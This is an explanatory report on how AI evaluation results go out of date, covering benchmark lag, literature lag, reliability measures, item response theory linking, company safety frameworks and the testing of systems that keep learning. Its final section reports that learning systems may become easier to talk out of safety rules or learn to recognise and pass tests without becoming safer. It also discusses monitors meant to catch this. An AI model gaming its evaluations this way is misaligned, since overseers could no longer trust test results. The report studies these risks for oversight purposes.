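Testers can cause a similar problem by keeping the same limits for years, as AISI's cyber results showed. Suppose an old set-up and a better one both give a horizon of one hour today, but the horizon doubles every eight months with the old set-up and every five months with the better one. After 20 months, the old set-up gives 5.7 hours and the better one 16. Anyone who sees only the old set-up's results will see a smooth upward curve and no sign of the gap.

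Changing the conditions can also hide progress. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent in commercial use whose interviews are scored by human reviewers. Between 9 May and 10 August 2026, its average score rose by only 0.13 standard deviations, but a change in the mix of reviewers had lowered the average by 0.34. After adjustment for who reviewed which interviews, the estimated rise was 0.48. Even this figure may partly reflect changes in who took part in the interviews, since the recordings contained no information about that.

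### Products that change under the same name

People often test a product, such as ChatGPT, instead of a fixed model. The company can later replace the model inside the product, and the old test result will still appear to describe the product.

The name "ChatGPT" has referred to very different models. In 2023, free users got GPT-3.5, while subscribers could use GPT-4, which scores 12.6 points higher on the ECI. In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o and began offering it to free users too. This ambiguity made it harder for Gringras and Salahshoor to work out which models researchers had tested. In 810 of the 8,775 papers they examined from 2025, the best model appeared to be GPT-3.5 or older. Only 174 of those papers named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", so a reader can't tell which model produced the results.

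A company that uses such a product may not notice when it gets worse. Suppose an assistant answers 80% of customers' requests correctly in May, and an update in June lowers this to 72%. The company checks 50 answers each month. The difference between two samples of that size has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so an 8-point drop would look like chance. The company would need to check about 440 answers each month to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The new model's benchmark scores might well be higher than the old one's.

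An agent's surroundings can also change while the model stays the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies move databases, update software tools and revise the documents an agent relies on. The researchers imitated some of this by changing how an airline's booking system returned its data. For example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber" and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. Most models coped well, so small format changes are probably not a major cause of hidden decline. The tests didn't cover larger changes, such as a reorganised database.

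### Benchmarks that agree because they share a flaw

When ten benchmarks show the same improvement, it's reasonable to trust the result more than if only one did, provided their errors are independent. If each benchmark has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 5/√10, or about 1.6 points.

Now suppose developers have also trained their models on tasks in the style of these benchmarks, which raises every score by 8 points. The average is 8 points too high, give or take 1.6. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would reduce the 1.6-point uncertainty but not the 8-point error. The spread between the scores also stays the same, because they all rose by the same amount. If the shared error grew by a few points every year, scores would rise across the benchmarks, and no one could tell from them how much of the improvement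 was real.

Measures can also agree because they all cover the same part of a job. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), three measures showed that a system had become much better at finding relevant code for an agent to read. But the agent's final reward across 370 tasks rose by only 0.0349, because its success also depended on how it used the code. The first estimate of the uncertainty in that reward was too low. It treated the tasks as independent, although they came from only 46 code repositories and tasks from the same repository tend to resemble each other.

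### Old results that people cite as current

A finding about one model can also become misleading, even if the test and the model stay the same, when people cite it as evidence of what "AI" can do. For such claims, actual capability means what the best available models can do when well elicited.

Epoch AI puts recent progress at the frontier at about 15 ECI points a year. Suppose a team tests the best available model in January 2025 and publishes the results in October 2025, and a government report cites them in October 2026. The citation comes 21 months after the test:

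lag = 15 points a year × 1.75 years ≈ 26 points

This is more than the difference between GPT-4 (125.8) and GPT-5 (150.0). A reader who took the government report as a description of current AI would be about as wrong as someone who tried GPT-4 and assumed GPT-5 was no better. Nobody in this example made a testing mistake, and a nine-month delay is not unusual for an academic paper.

The size of the lag depends on the rate of progress. Gringras and Salahshoor give Epoch's average for March 2023 to April 2026 as about 12.5 ECI points a year. At that rate, the lag would be about 22 points, slightly less than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. ECI points don't translate directly into success on a particular job, so a 26-point improvement might turn failure into success on one task and make no difference on another.

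### How far the research literature is behind

The example assumes the team tested the best model available, but most researchers don't. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that reported tests of named models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

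Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model each paper tested, by ECI score, with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. They could do this for 12,668 papers. The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 17% of the papers tested the best model available.

The median gap grew by 4.07 points a year, with a 95% interval from 3.75 to 4.45. The frontier advanced by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in the literature were improving at roughly two-thirds of that pace. A separate study of 11,628 publications on language models in medicine used the time between a model's release and the paper's publication instead of ECI scores, and also found a growing delay.

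Gringras and Salahshoor divide the problem into three parts. Temporal lag means a newer and better model had come out by the time of the test. Tier lag means the researchers used a weaker model, such as GPT-4o mini, when the same company offered a stronger one from about the same date, such as GPT-4o. The third part is unreported settings, such as whether the model could use tools or reason before answering.

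Among the 4,014 papers where a stronger sibling was available, the median tier lag was 12.63 points. This doesn't measure the typical loss across the literature, because the calculation left out every paper that had used the strongest sibling. The median also depends heavily on one pair of models. In 2,588 of the papers, the comparison was between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which count as siblings only because their dates in the database are exactly 90 days apart, the longest interval allowed. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, and using that date lowers the median to 8.54. GPT-3.5 is also arguably an older generation than GPT-4, which would make the difference a temporal lag rather than a tier lag.

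Papers often leave out the settings used to test a model. Of 1,044 abstracts about models that could reason before answering, only 2.2% said whether reasoning was on. Of the 524 full papers that the researchers could check, 21.2% did. A paper that omits its settings may still have used good ones, but readers can't tell, and small losses from poor settings can add up. If nine settings each reduced a model's performance by 5%, and the losses were independent, the model would keep only 63% of its performance.

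In about 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%), the conclusions were about "AI" or language models as a class. The odds of this rose by 23% with each year of publication. Someone who reads only "language models fail at clinical diagnosis" can't tell that the researchers tested an old model without tools.

In medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% of the papers that could be scored had all these problems at once: they tested a model at least 12 points behind, used weak or unreported settings, and made a claim about AI in general without comparing the model with people. Requiring either the general claim or the missing comparison, instead of both, raised the share to 36.8%.

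### How much the 10.45 points can support

The figure of 10.45 depends on when the researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't say. Only 18.4% of the full papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could check gave a date. For the others, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. The result changes a lot with this assumption:

| Date of the test | Median gap (ECI points) |
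|---|---|
| Assumed to be the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days earlier | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 |

The smallest gap, 3.52, is the only one that doesn't depend on a guess. It suggests that many researchers tested fairly good models and then took a long time to publish. But papers that state their dates may not be typical. Medical papers stated a date much more often than coding papers, and so did papers that tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are often closer to the frontier than other companies' models. The median gap for the whole literature could therefore be well above 3.52 and still be below 10.45.

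The top row may matter more to a reader. On the day of publication, the model tested in the median paper was about 15 points behind the best one available, and this figure hardly depends on guesses about when the test took place. If the frontier kept advancing by 12.5 to 15 points a year, the model would be 27 to 30 points behind a year later. That gap is slightly larger than the one in the government report example, even though the team there had tested the best model.

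The ambiguity of "ChatGPT" matters less. The main analysis treated every unspecified ChatGPT as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and choosing the model by date instead lowered the median gap from 10.45 to 9.01. We can be more confident that the gap is growing than about its exact size, because it grew under every assumed delay and on two other scales of model capability.

None of this shows that the papers' conclusions are wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor say that a conclusion based on a model far behind the frontier can still be true, and they didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models. They also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, and found no sign of this (estimated difference −0.29 points, interval −0.79 to +0.20).

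Negative conclusions about what AI can do are more likely to go out of date than positive ones. If an old model could summarise a contract correctly, a better one probably can too, but a task the old model failed may be possible with the next release. A policymaker reading an old paper should therefore be more cautious about the failures it reports than the successes, unless the successes came from contaminated tests.

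The ECI is also built from benchmark scores, so the study compares one nominal capability with another. If benchmarks overstate the capability of the newest models more than that of older ones, the real gap between old and new models is smaller than the gap in their ECI scores. The study shows that the literature mostly describes models that others had already overtaken on benchmarks, but not how much better the newer models would do in a clinic or a classroom.

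### Forecasts that were nearly out of date at once

Forecasts give some idea of whether people who follow AI closely also have outdated beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, respondents predicted how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year, for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

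When the survey opened, the longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, within three weeks of the survey's start, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median, and the increase was about 84% of what experts expected by December.

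METR had tested an early version of the model in March. When the survey opened, a model with about twice the published horizon already existed, but the chart didn't include it. Although the delay was only about two months, much shorter than in academic publishing, it left forecasters starting from a figure that was too low.

This is one result on one measure, and a single strong model can cause a sudden jump. The experts' forecast would still have been close if progress had nearly stopped after May. Their longer-term forecast also suggests that they expected a slowdown. If the horizon grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, it is doubling about every seven months, and at that pace it would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027. The median expert expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. People can expect progress to slow down even when their information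 is fully up to date.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 by an average of 0.20 levels on a scale that goes up to 10. Superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39, and the public by only 0.07. The public may have raised their forecasts less because they hear about new models later, but they may also have different views about how quickly society will adopt them.

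### Accuracy that rises faster than reliability

Old results and frozen tests mostly make current AI look weaker than it is. The gap can also grow in the other direction, making AI look stronger than it is, if benchmark accuracy improves faster than the qualities people need to rely on an agent. Actual capability here means how the agent typically performs in use, especially when nobody checks its work.

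Average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent will succeed on the same task tomorrow. Suppose half of a company's tasks are easy and half are hard:

| Agent | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Accuracy | Tasks it always gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| New | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

Accuracy has risen by 25 points, but the share of tasks that the company can safely leave to the agent hasn't changed. If the manager uses accuracy to estimate that share, the gap has grown from 0 to 25 points.

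Rabanser and colleagues tested whether this is happening. They ran 15 models, released over 24 months by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. For τ-bench, the customer-service test, they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made some tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

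These tests yield three main scores. Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. Robustness compares the agent's accuracy under disturbed conditions with its normal accuracy. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The overall reliability score is the average of the three.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability may be easier to achieve on τ-bench because the agent has a limited set of actions, while GAIA's open-ended tasks can go wrong in more ways. Many everyday office tasks are probably closer to GAIA in this respect.

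The details are more mixed than the overall score. Most models recovered well from failed tools, but some did much worse when instructions were reworded. Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. If an agent gets 70% of its answers right and reports 70% confidence in each, its average confidence is accurate, but a user still doesn't know which answers to check. On safety, which Rabanser and colleagues scored separately, the newest models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

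Part of the difference between accuracy and reliability comes from how the researchers defined reliability. If *p* is an agent's success rate on a task, the consistency of its outcomes on that task is

(2p − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the example above, the old agent has an average consistency of 1 and the new one has 0.5, although the new agent is at least as good on every task. A model that starts to succeed sometimes on tasks it always used to fail will therefore look less consistent. This may help explain why smaller models often scored as well as or better than larger ones. Inconsistency still matters, because a company may find it easier to plan around an agent that always fails at a task than one that fails unpredictably.

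The study's general pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage, partly because the study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. An earlier version, which covered 14 models, reported outcome consistency scores from 30% to 75%, but readers later found a mistake in the calculation as stated.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, a post about that earlier version, that their concern might turn out to be wrong if accuracy becomes high enough to make unpredictable failures acceptably rare. They think unsupervised high-stakes work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would make ten mistakes a day at 99% accuracy, one a day at 99.9%, and one every 100 days at 99.999%.

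Reliability may also be improving fast enough, even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in the earlier version continued in a straight line, agents would become perfectly reliable in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. Two years of data from two benchmarks are too little to tell which is right.

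An agent's errors matter more when nobody checks its work before it takes effect. A programmer who reads every suggestion can reject the bad ones, so a coding assistant that is right 90% of the time may be very useful. If an agent with the same accuracy issues refunds by itself, one customer in ten gets the wrong result, and the company may not find out until someone complains.

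## How does continual evaluation work, and what can it not fix?

Continual evaluation is the practice of renewing tests and re-testing models on a schedule or at set triggers. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test result holds for the model, the test conditions and the state of the world at the time of the test.
2. Models, testing methods and the world all change.
3. People keep basing decisions on a result after these changes.
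4. Someone therefore has to renew the result whenever a change could be large enough to alter a decision.

There is good evidence for the premises. Companies replace the model behind a product name, larger token budgets raise the scores of unchanged models, and answer keys go out of date. The conclusion has to include the condition about size, because testing costs money and many changes are too small to matter. Roughly, a new test is worth running when

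chance that the result changes the decision × loss avoided > cost of the test

If a test costs $20,000 and has a 5% chance of preventing a $1 million mistake, it avoids $50,000 in losses on average. But nobody knows that probability in advance, so testers rely on schedules and triggers instead.

### Tests with dated tasks

The simplest way to renew a benchmark is to keep adding tasks that are newer than the models. The tester records when each task was published and counts only those published after a model's training data ended. Actual capability here means average performance on new tasks of the same kind.

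LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024, collects new problems from programming contests. It found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that the contest site LeetCode had published from September 2023 onwards, about when the models' training data ended. LiveBench, also from 2024, draws on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and a program marks the answers. At its launch, no model scored above 65%. SWE-rebench, which the cloud company Nebius launched in 2025, automatically collects recent software repairs from GitHub and flags results on tasks that are older than the model. The SWE-rebench paper compared scores on it with scores on SWE-bench Verified, and concluded that contamination might have inflated some of the SWE-bench Verified scores.

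Lower scores on newer tasks don't prove contamination, because the newer tasks may be harder. To check for this, evaluators can also test a model trained before any of the tasks existed. Suppose model A scores 70% on the older tasks and 50% on the newer ones, while the earlier model B scores 55% and 48%. B's 7-point drop reflects the change in difficulty, so about 13 of the 20 points that A lost need another explanation. This estimate is approximate because harder tasks may not lower every model's score by the same amount.

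Fresh test sets also tend to be small. If 50 suitable tasks appear each month, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 7 points. The difference between two months' scores has a standard error of 10 points, so even a 15-point fall could be chance. Pooling six months of tasks would reduce that error to about 4 points, but the oldest tasks would then have been public for half a year.

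The protection also ends when the updates stop. LiveCodeBench's sixth release covers problems up to April 2025, so a model whose training data ended in 2026 could have seen all of them. A benchmark can still be called "live", and people can still report scores on an old release, long after its problems are no longer newer than the training data of the models being tested.

New tasks can contain errors too, as FrontierMath's did, and people have less time to find them if a benchmark replaces its tasks every few months. Developers can also train on each release, which can keep scores inflated on the next one if its questions have the same form.

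Replacing a benchmark's questions with new ones of the same type also does not make it a better measure of the ability it is named for. LiveBench's reasoning test is supposed to measure only logical and spatial reasoning. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated the demands of its questions and found that they required several other abilities too.

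A company can generate new test tasks from its own rules instead of waiting for them to appear. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for businesses that build products on language models. It gives the example of Air Canada, which a Canadian court held liable after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline's policy didn't allow. General benchmarks could hardly have predicted that mistake. An airline could test for it by having a language model play a prankster, a panicked traveller or someone trying to get a discount, while a program checks the chatbot's replies against the policy.

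The airline could rerun such a test after every update, and each run would produce new conversations. However, simulated customers can be easier to deal with than real people, as the experiments with τ-bench showed. The results would also apply only to the airline's own rules. Saxon and colleagues accept this, because they think businesses should stop using general benchmarks for deployment decisions.

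### One scale for changing tests

Updating a test's tasks makes old and new scores hard to compare. A model that scored 60% on January's tasks may be better or worse than one that scored 60% on June's. Testers can run the old model on the new tasks, but only if its developer still offers it.

Item response theory allows an indirect comparison. The version used earlier in connection with saturation had an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *b* for each question. A fuller version adds a slope *a*, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

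P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Taking logarithms of the odds gives a straight line:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

The same formula can describe a whole test if *P* is the model's score and *b* is the test's difficulty. In this example, models X and Y took both an old test and a new one, while W took only the old test and Z only the new one.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
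|---|---|---|---|
| W | 50% | – | 0 |
| X | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | – | 73% | 4 |

The scale needs a starting point, so the tester gives the old test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The abilities of W, X and Y are then the log-odds of their scores of 50%, 73% and 88%, which are about 0, 1 and 2. On the new test, the log-odds for X and Y are −2 and −1. They rise by 1 when ability rises by 1, so the new test also has a slope of 1, and its difficulty is 3. Z's score of 73% has log-odds of 1, so its ability is 3 + 1 = 4.

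The scale lets us compare Z and W, although they never took the same test. It also shows that 73% means very different things on the two tests. X and Z both scored 73%, but Z is three units better and would be expected to get about 98% on the old test.

The link between the tests is only as accurate as the results of X and Y. Suppose both had memorised some of the old questions and would otherwise have scored 62% and 82% on the old test. Their true abilities would be 0.5 and 1.5, the new test's difficulty 2.5, and Z's ability 3.5. The contamination would have raised Z's estimated ability by half a unit, even though Z never took the contaminated test.

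The ECI links tests in this way on a much larger scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program looks for the ability of each model, and the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, that best reproduce all the scores. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because those models link the benchmarks only weakly. On the original scale, before Epoch AI converted it to the index's larger numbers, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

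Ho and colleagues checked whether these abilities could predict METR's time horizons. The abilities accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. LiveBench and SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing the average, although these comparisons involved few models. Time horizons are also test results, so the check shows that two test-based measures agree, not that either matches performance in real work.

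A common scale also inherits the faults of the tests it combines. The formula assumes that a strong enough model will score close to 100%, so a grader that rejects correct answers makes the strongest models look weaker than they are. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. And a single number hides differences between kinds of work. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

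The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method with Zhou, Pacchiardi and others, objects that the scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. Holding WinoGrande's values constant fixes the scale's zero and unit, but new results can still change the estimated difficulty of another benchmark, and so the estimated ability of every model tested on it. Comparisons between models should therefore use numbers from the same edition of the index. The scale can still track progress, because the researchers can recalculate all the abilities whenever they add data.

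### Choosing questions to suit the model

A tester can make re-testing cheaper by giving each model only questions near its level. In item response theory, the information from one question is

a² × P(1 − P)

A test question provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions.

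An adaptive test usually starts with a question of medium difficulty. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that level. The test stops when the standard error of the estimate is small enough. Some exams for people, such as the GMAT for business schools, have worked this way since the 1990s.

For example, suppose a test has 100 questions with a slope of 1 and difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4. For a model with an ability of 3, the full test gives a standard error of about 0.33. About 37 questions with difficulties close to 3 would give the same precision, if the tester had that many. Using 63 fewer questions saves only 63 cents per model if each question costs a cent, but nearly $19,000 if each is an agent task that costs $300.

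Adaptive testing depends on knowing how hard each question is, which testers usually estimate from the results of earlier models. A question that no earlier model could answer looks very hard, but its stored answer may be wrong. An adaptive test would tend to give such questions to the strongest models and could underestimate the models that matter most for safety, so someone would have to check the hardest questions by hand. Adaptive selection also can't raise a test's ceiling.

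### Profiles of what a task demands

ADeLe, short for AI Evaluation with Demand Levels, rates what each question requires, using 18 rubrics written by Zhou and colleagues. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is (atypicality) and how much work it involves (volume). Each rating runs from 0 to "5 or above". For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

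A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers ran 15 models on these questions and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level on each scale. To keep a question's other demands from dominating, they counted it at a given level only if none of those demands was higher. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

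In a simple case with four scales, a model might have abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a new task might have demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model has only a 2. An average benchmark score couldn't identify this weakness, since it gives the same chance of success for every question.

To predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a question the language model got right received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

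| Questions predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 |

On a benchmark it had never seen, the method therefore ordered about three in four such pairs correctly. That could help a company decide which requests to send to a model and which to a person, but many predictions would still be wrong. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions did equally well on familiar tasks and slightly worse on unseen ones. It also took about 300 hours to train for each model tested, compared with four seconds for the method based on demands.

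The ratings can also help explain why researchers disagree about what AI can do. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) gives reasoning as an example. Some tests meant to measure it need only basic problem-solving, while others need advanced logic and specialist knowledge, so a model can pass one kind and fail the other.

ADeLe's scales have an advantage over the ECI when tests change, because a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models researchers have tested. The profile is still affected by which language model rates the questions. If researchers switched to a newer rating model, they would need to have it rate some old questions again, because if its ratings differed, old and new profiles might no longer be comparable.

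The published results also cover a narrow range of conditions. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1, got 84% of the questions right, and the set had too few very hard questions to measure such models well. Accuracy on unseen benchmarks fell most for models that reason before answering, as most frontier models now do. The set included only about 300 questions about understanding other people and few tasks for agents. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it built the first version, and has asked other researchers to help develop new versions. Until someone tests the method on long agent tasks, its success with exam-style questions is weak evidence that it can predict performance on them.

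### When developers have to test again

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that links protective measures to dangerous capabilities. Actual capability means the best a model can do when well elicited. The frameworks are company policies, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such documents have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

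Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models and some internal ones. Two events require an extra analysis between reports:

- Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed.
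- Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research. It then has 30 days to publish.

The timetable applies to reports, which must include test results for the models they cover, but the rules on contents don't require Anthropic to repeat tests on a model it has already covered. Anthropic also decides whether a model is "significantly more capable". Judging this requires a test on which a model can score higher than the previous one did, so with a saturated benchmark, Anthropic could miss a significant improvement that would have led to better testing.

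One of the policy's capability thresholds depends on the speed of progress across the whole field. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if, among other conditions, progress in overall AI capabilities reaches twice its previous fastest sustained rate and automation is a plausible cause. Detecting such a doubling requires a measure like the ECI. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling within two to three months under moderate noise. But when they simulated steady progress, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for investigation, and a safety team would need other evidence before acting on one.

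Anthropic's earlier experience shows that testing more often can make the tests worse. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This seems reasonable, since weak elicitation can make a model look much less capable than it is, but a longer interval can leave new capabilities unmeasured for longer.

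OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. It covers new frontier models, and existing ones if a change in deployment, such as opening them to fine-tuning, makes earlier findings out of date. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on legal requirements in May 2026, it said the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

An unreleased model can also need reassessment within days. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in Astra's coding and hacking abilities. These results and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude overnight that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A fixed six-month schedule would have been far too slow to catch this.

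Triggers can also be based on the amount of computation used in training. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set the aim of evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective computation and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Computation is a useful trigger because developers can measure it before they know what a model can do. But it misses improvements made after training, such as a better harness or a larger token budget.

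The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more of these changes. Companies that sign it agree to update their risk report on a model when its capabilities change materially, including through new tools or more computing power per answer. An update can also be required after serious incidents, major changes in how the model is used, or developments that undermine the validity of the original tests or substantially improve testing methods. Signatories also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed.

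Re-evaluating a model when better testing methods appear covers cases the other triggers miss, where the model stays the same but its earlier result turns out to be too low. The company still has to notice the new method and decide that it makes a material difference.

The policies also change. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so any citation of its triggers needs a version number. Outside checks are limited too. Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed externally if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits a lot of important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's oversight bodies, can also request a review of any report.

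### Systems that keep learning after release

Re-testing on a schedule works best when the model stays the same between tests. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that this is less and less true. They distinguish three ways for a system to learn in use:

| Where the learning is stored | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Until the session ends | A model follows a correction the user made earlier |
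| An external memory | Across sessions | A chatbot remembers a user's preferences |
| The model's weights | Across sessions | A coding assistant updates itself from accepted suggestions |

The first two are already widely used. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses "continual learning" only for the third, and judged in January 2026 that it was not yet used at scale in frontier models. The distinction matters because a harmful entry in a memory can be deleted, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

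Learning can change a system in ways its developer didn't intend. In long conversations, some models already become less accurate or easier to talk out of their safety rules. If a system's weights were updated based on user satisfaction, it might learn that people who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, and gradually refuse less. Ordinary training provides indirect evidence of such side effects. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began talking about goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "nerdy" personality.

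A test of a system that changes with use measures it at only one moment, and copies used by different people become increasingly different. Testing every copy after every change would be far too expensive. If a million users each had their own copy, testing each one once a month at $10 a test would cost $10 million a month.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose to evaluate a system's whole development, which they call its trajectory. Before release, testers would put many copies through long series of interactions in a sandbox. Some copies would get inputs the testers chose, including attacks. Others would deal with simulated users or choose their own next steps. At regular intervals, the testers would switch off learning and measure what each copy could do and how it tended to behave.

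These records would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how often. They would also be used to train a monitor, a separate program that predicts how a copy will change from its current state and upcoming inputs. After release, the monitor could warn the developer that a particular user's copy was heading towards unsafe behaviour before anyone had fully tested it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that such systems, if tested continually, could learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer. Switching off learning in the copy being tested also prevents it from adapting to the tests as it takes them. But the system might still learn to recognise the tests by other means, such as from users' discussions of them.

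The proposal could fail if small differences between copies grow quickly. Suppose the difference between two copies doubles every 10 sessions. Measuring a copy's state 1,000 times more precisely would then extend a reliable forecast by only about 100 sessions, because 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰. Weather forecasts have this problem, and Pacchiardi and colleagues think it plausible that learning systems do too. Evaluators could show that the problem exists by finding one pair of similar copies that diverge, but they couldn't rule it out no matter how many pairs stayed similar.

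A sandbox can also miss rare outcomes. If 1,000 simulated copies all stay safe, the 95% upper limit on the share that become unsafe is about 0.3%. Among a million users, that could mean about 3,000 unsafe copies. Even this limit holds only if the simulated interactions resemble real ones, and an attacker would look for sequences the testers hadn't tried.

Developers could reduce these problems by building systems that are easier to evaluate. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, so that it stays within the period for which forecasts are reliable. They also suggest circuit-breakers that pause or undo learning when a monitor can no longer predict how the system will change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting how far a system may drift from the tested version before it is evaluated again.

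These are all still proposals. Nobody has shown that a monitor trained in a sandbox can predict the behaviour of a general-purpose system over months of real use. A drift limit would also need to measure how much a system has changed in a way that reflects safety, since a small change to the weights could remove an important refusal, while a large one might only teach the system a new programming library. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with today's chatbots and agents, whose memories already change between sessions, to find out how predictable they are before developers let the weights change as well.
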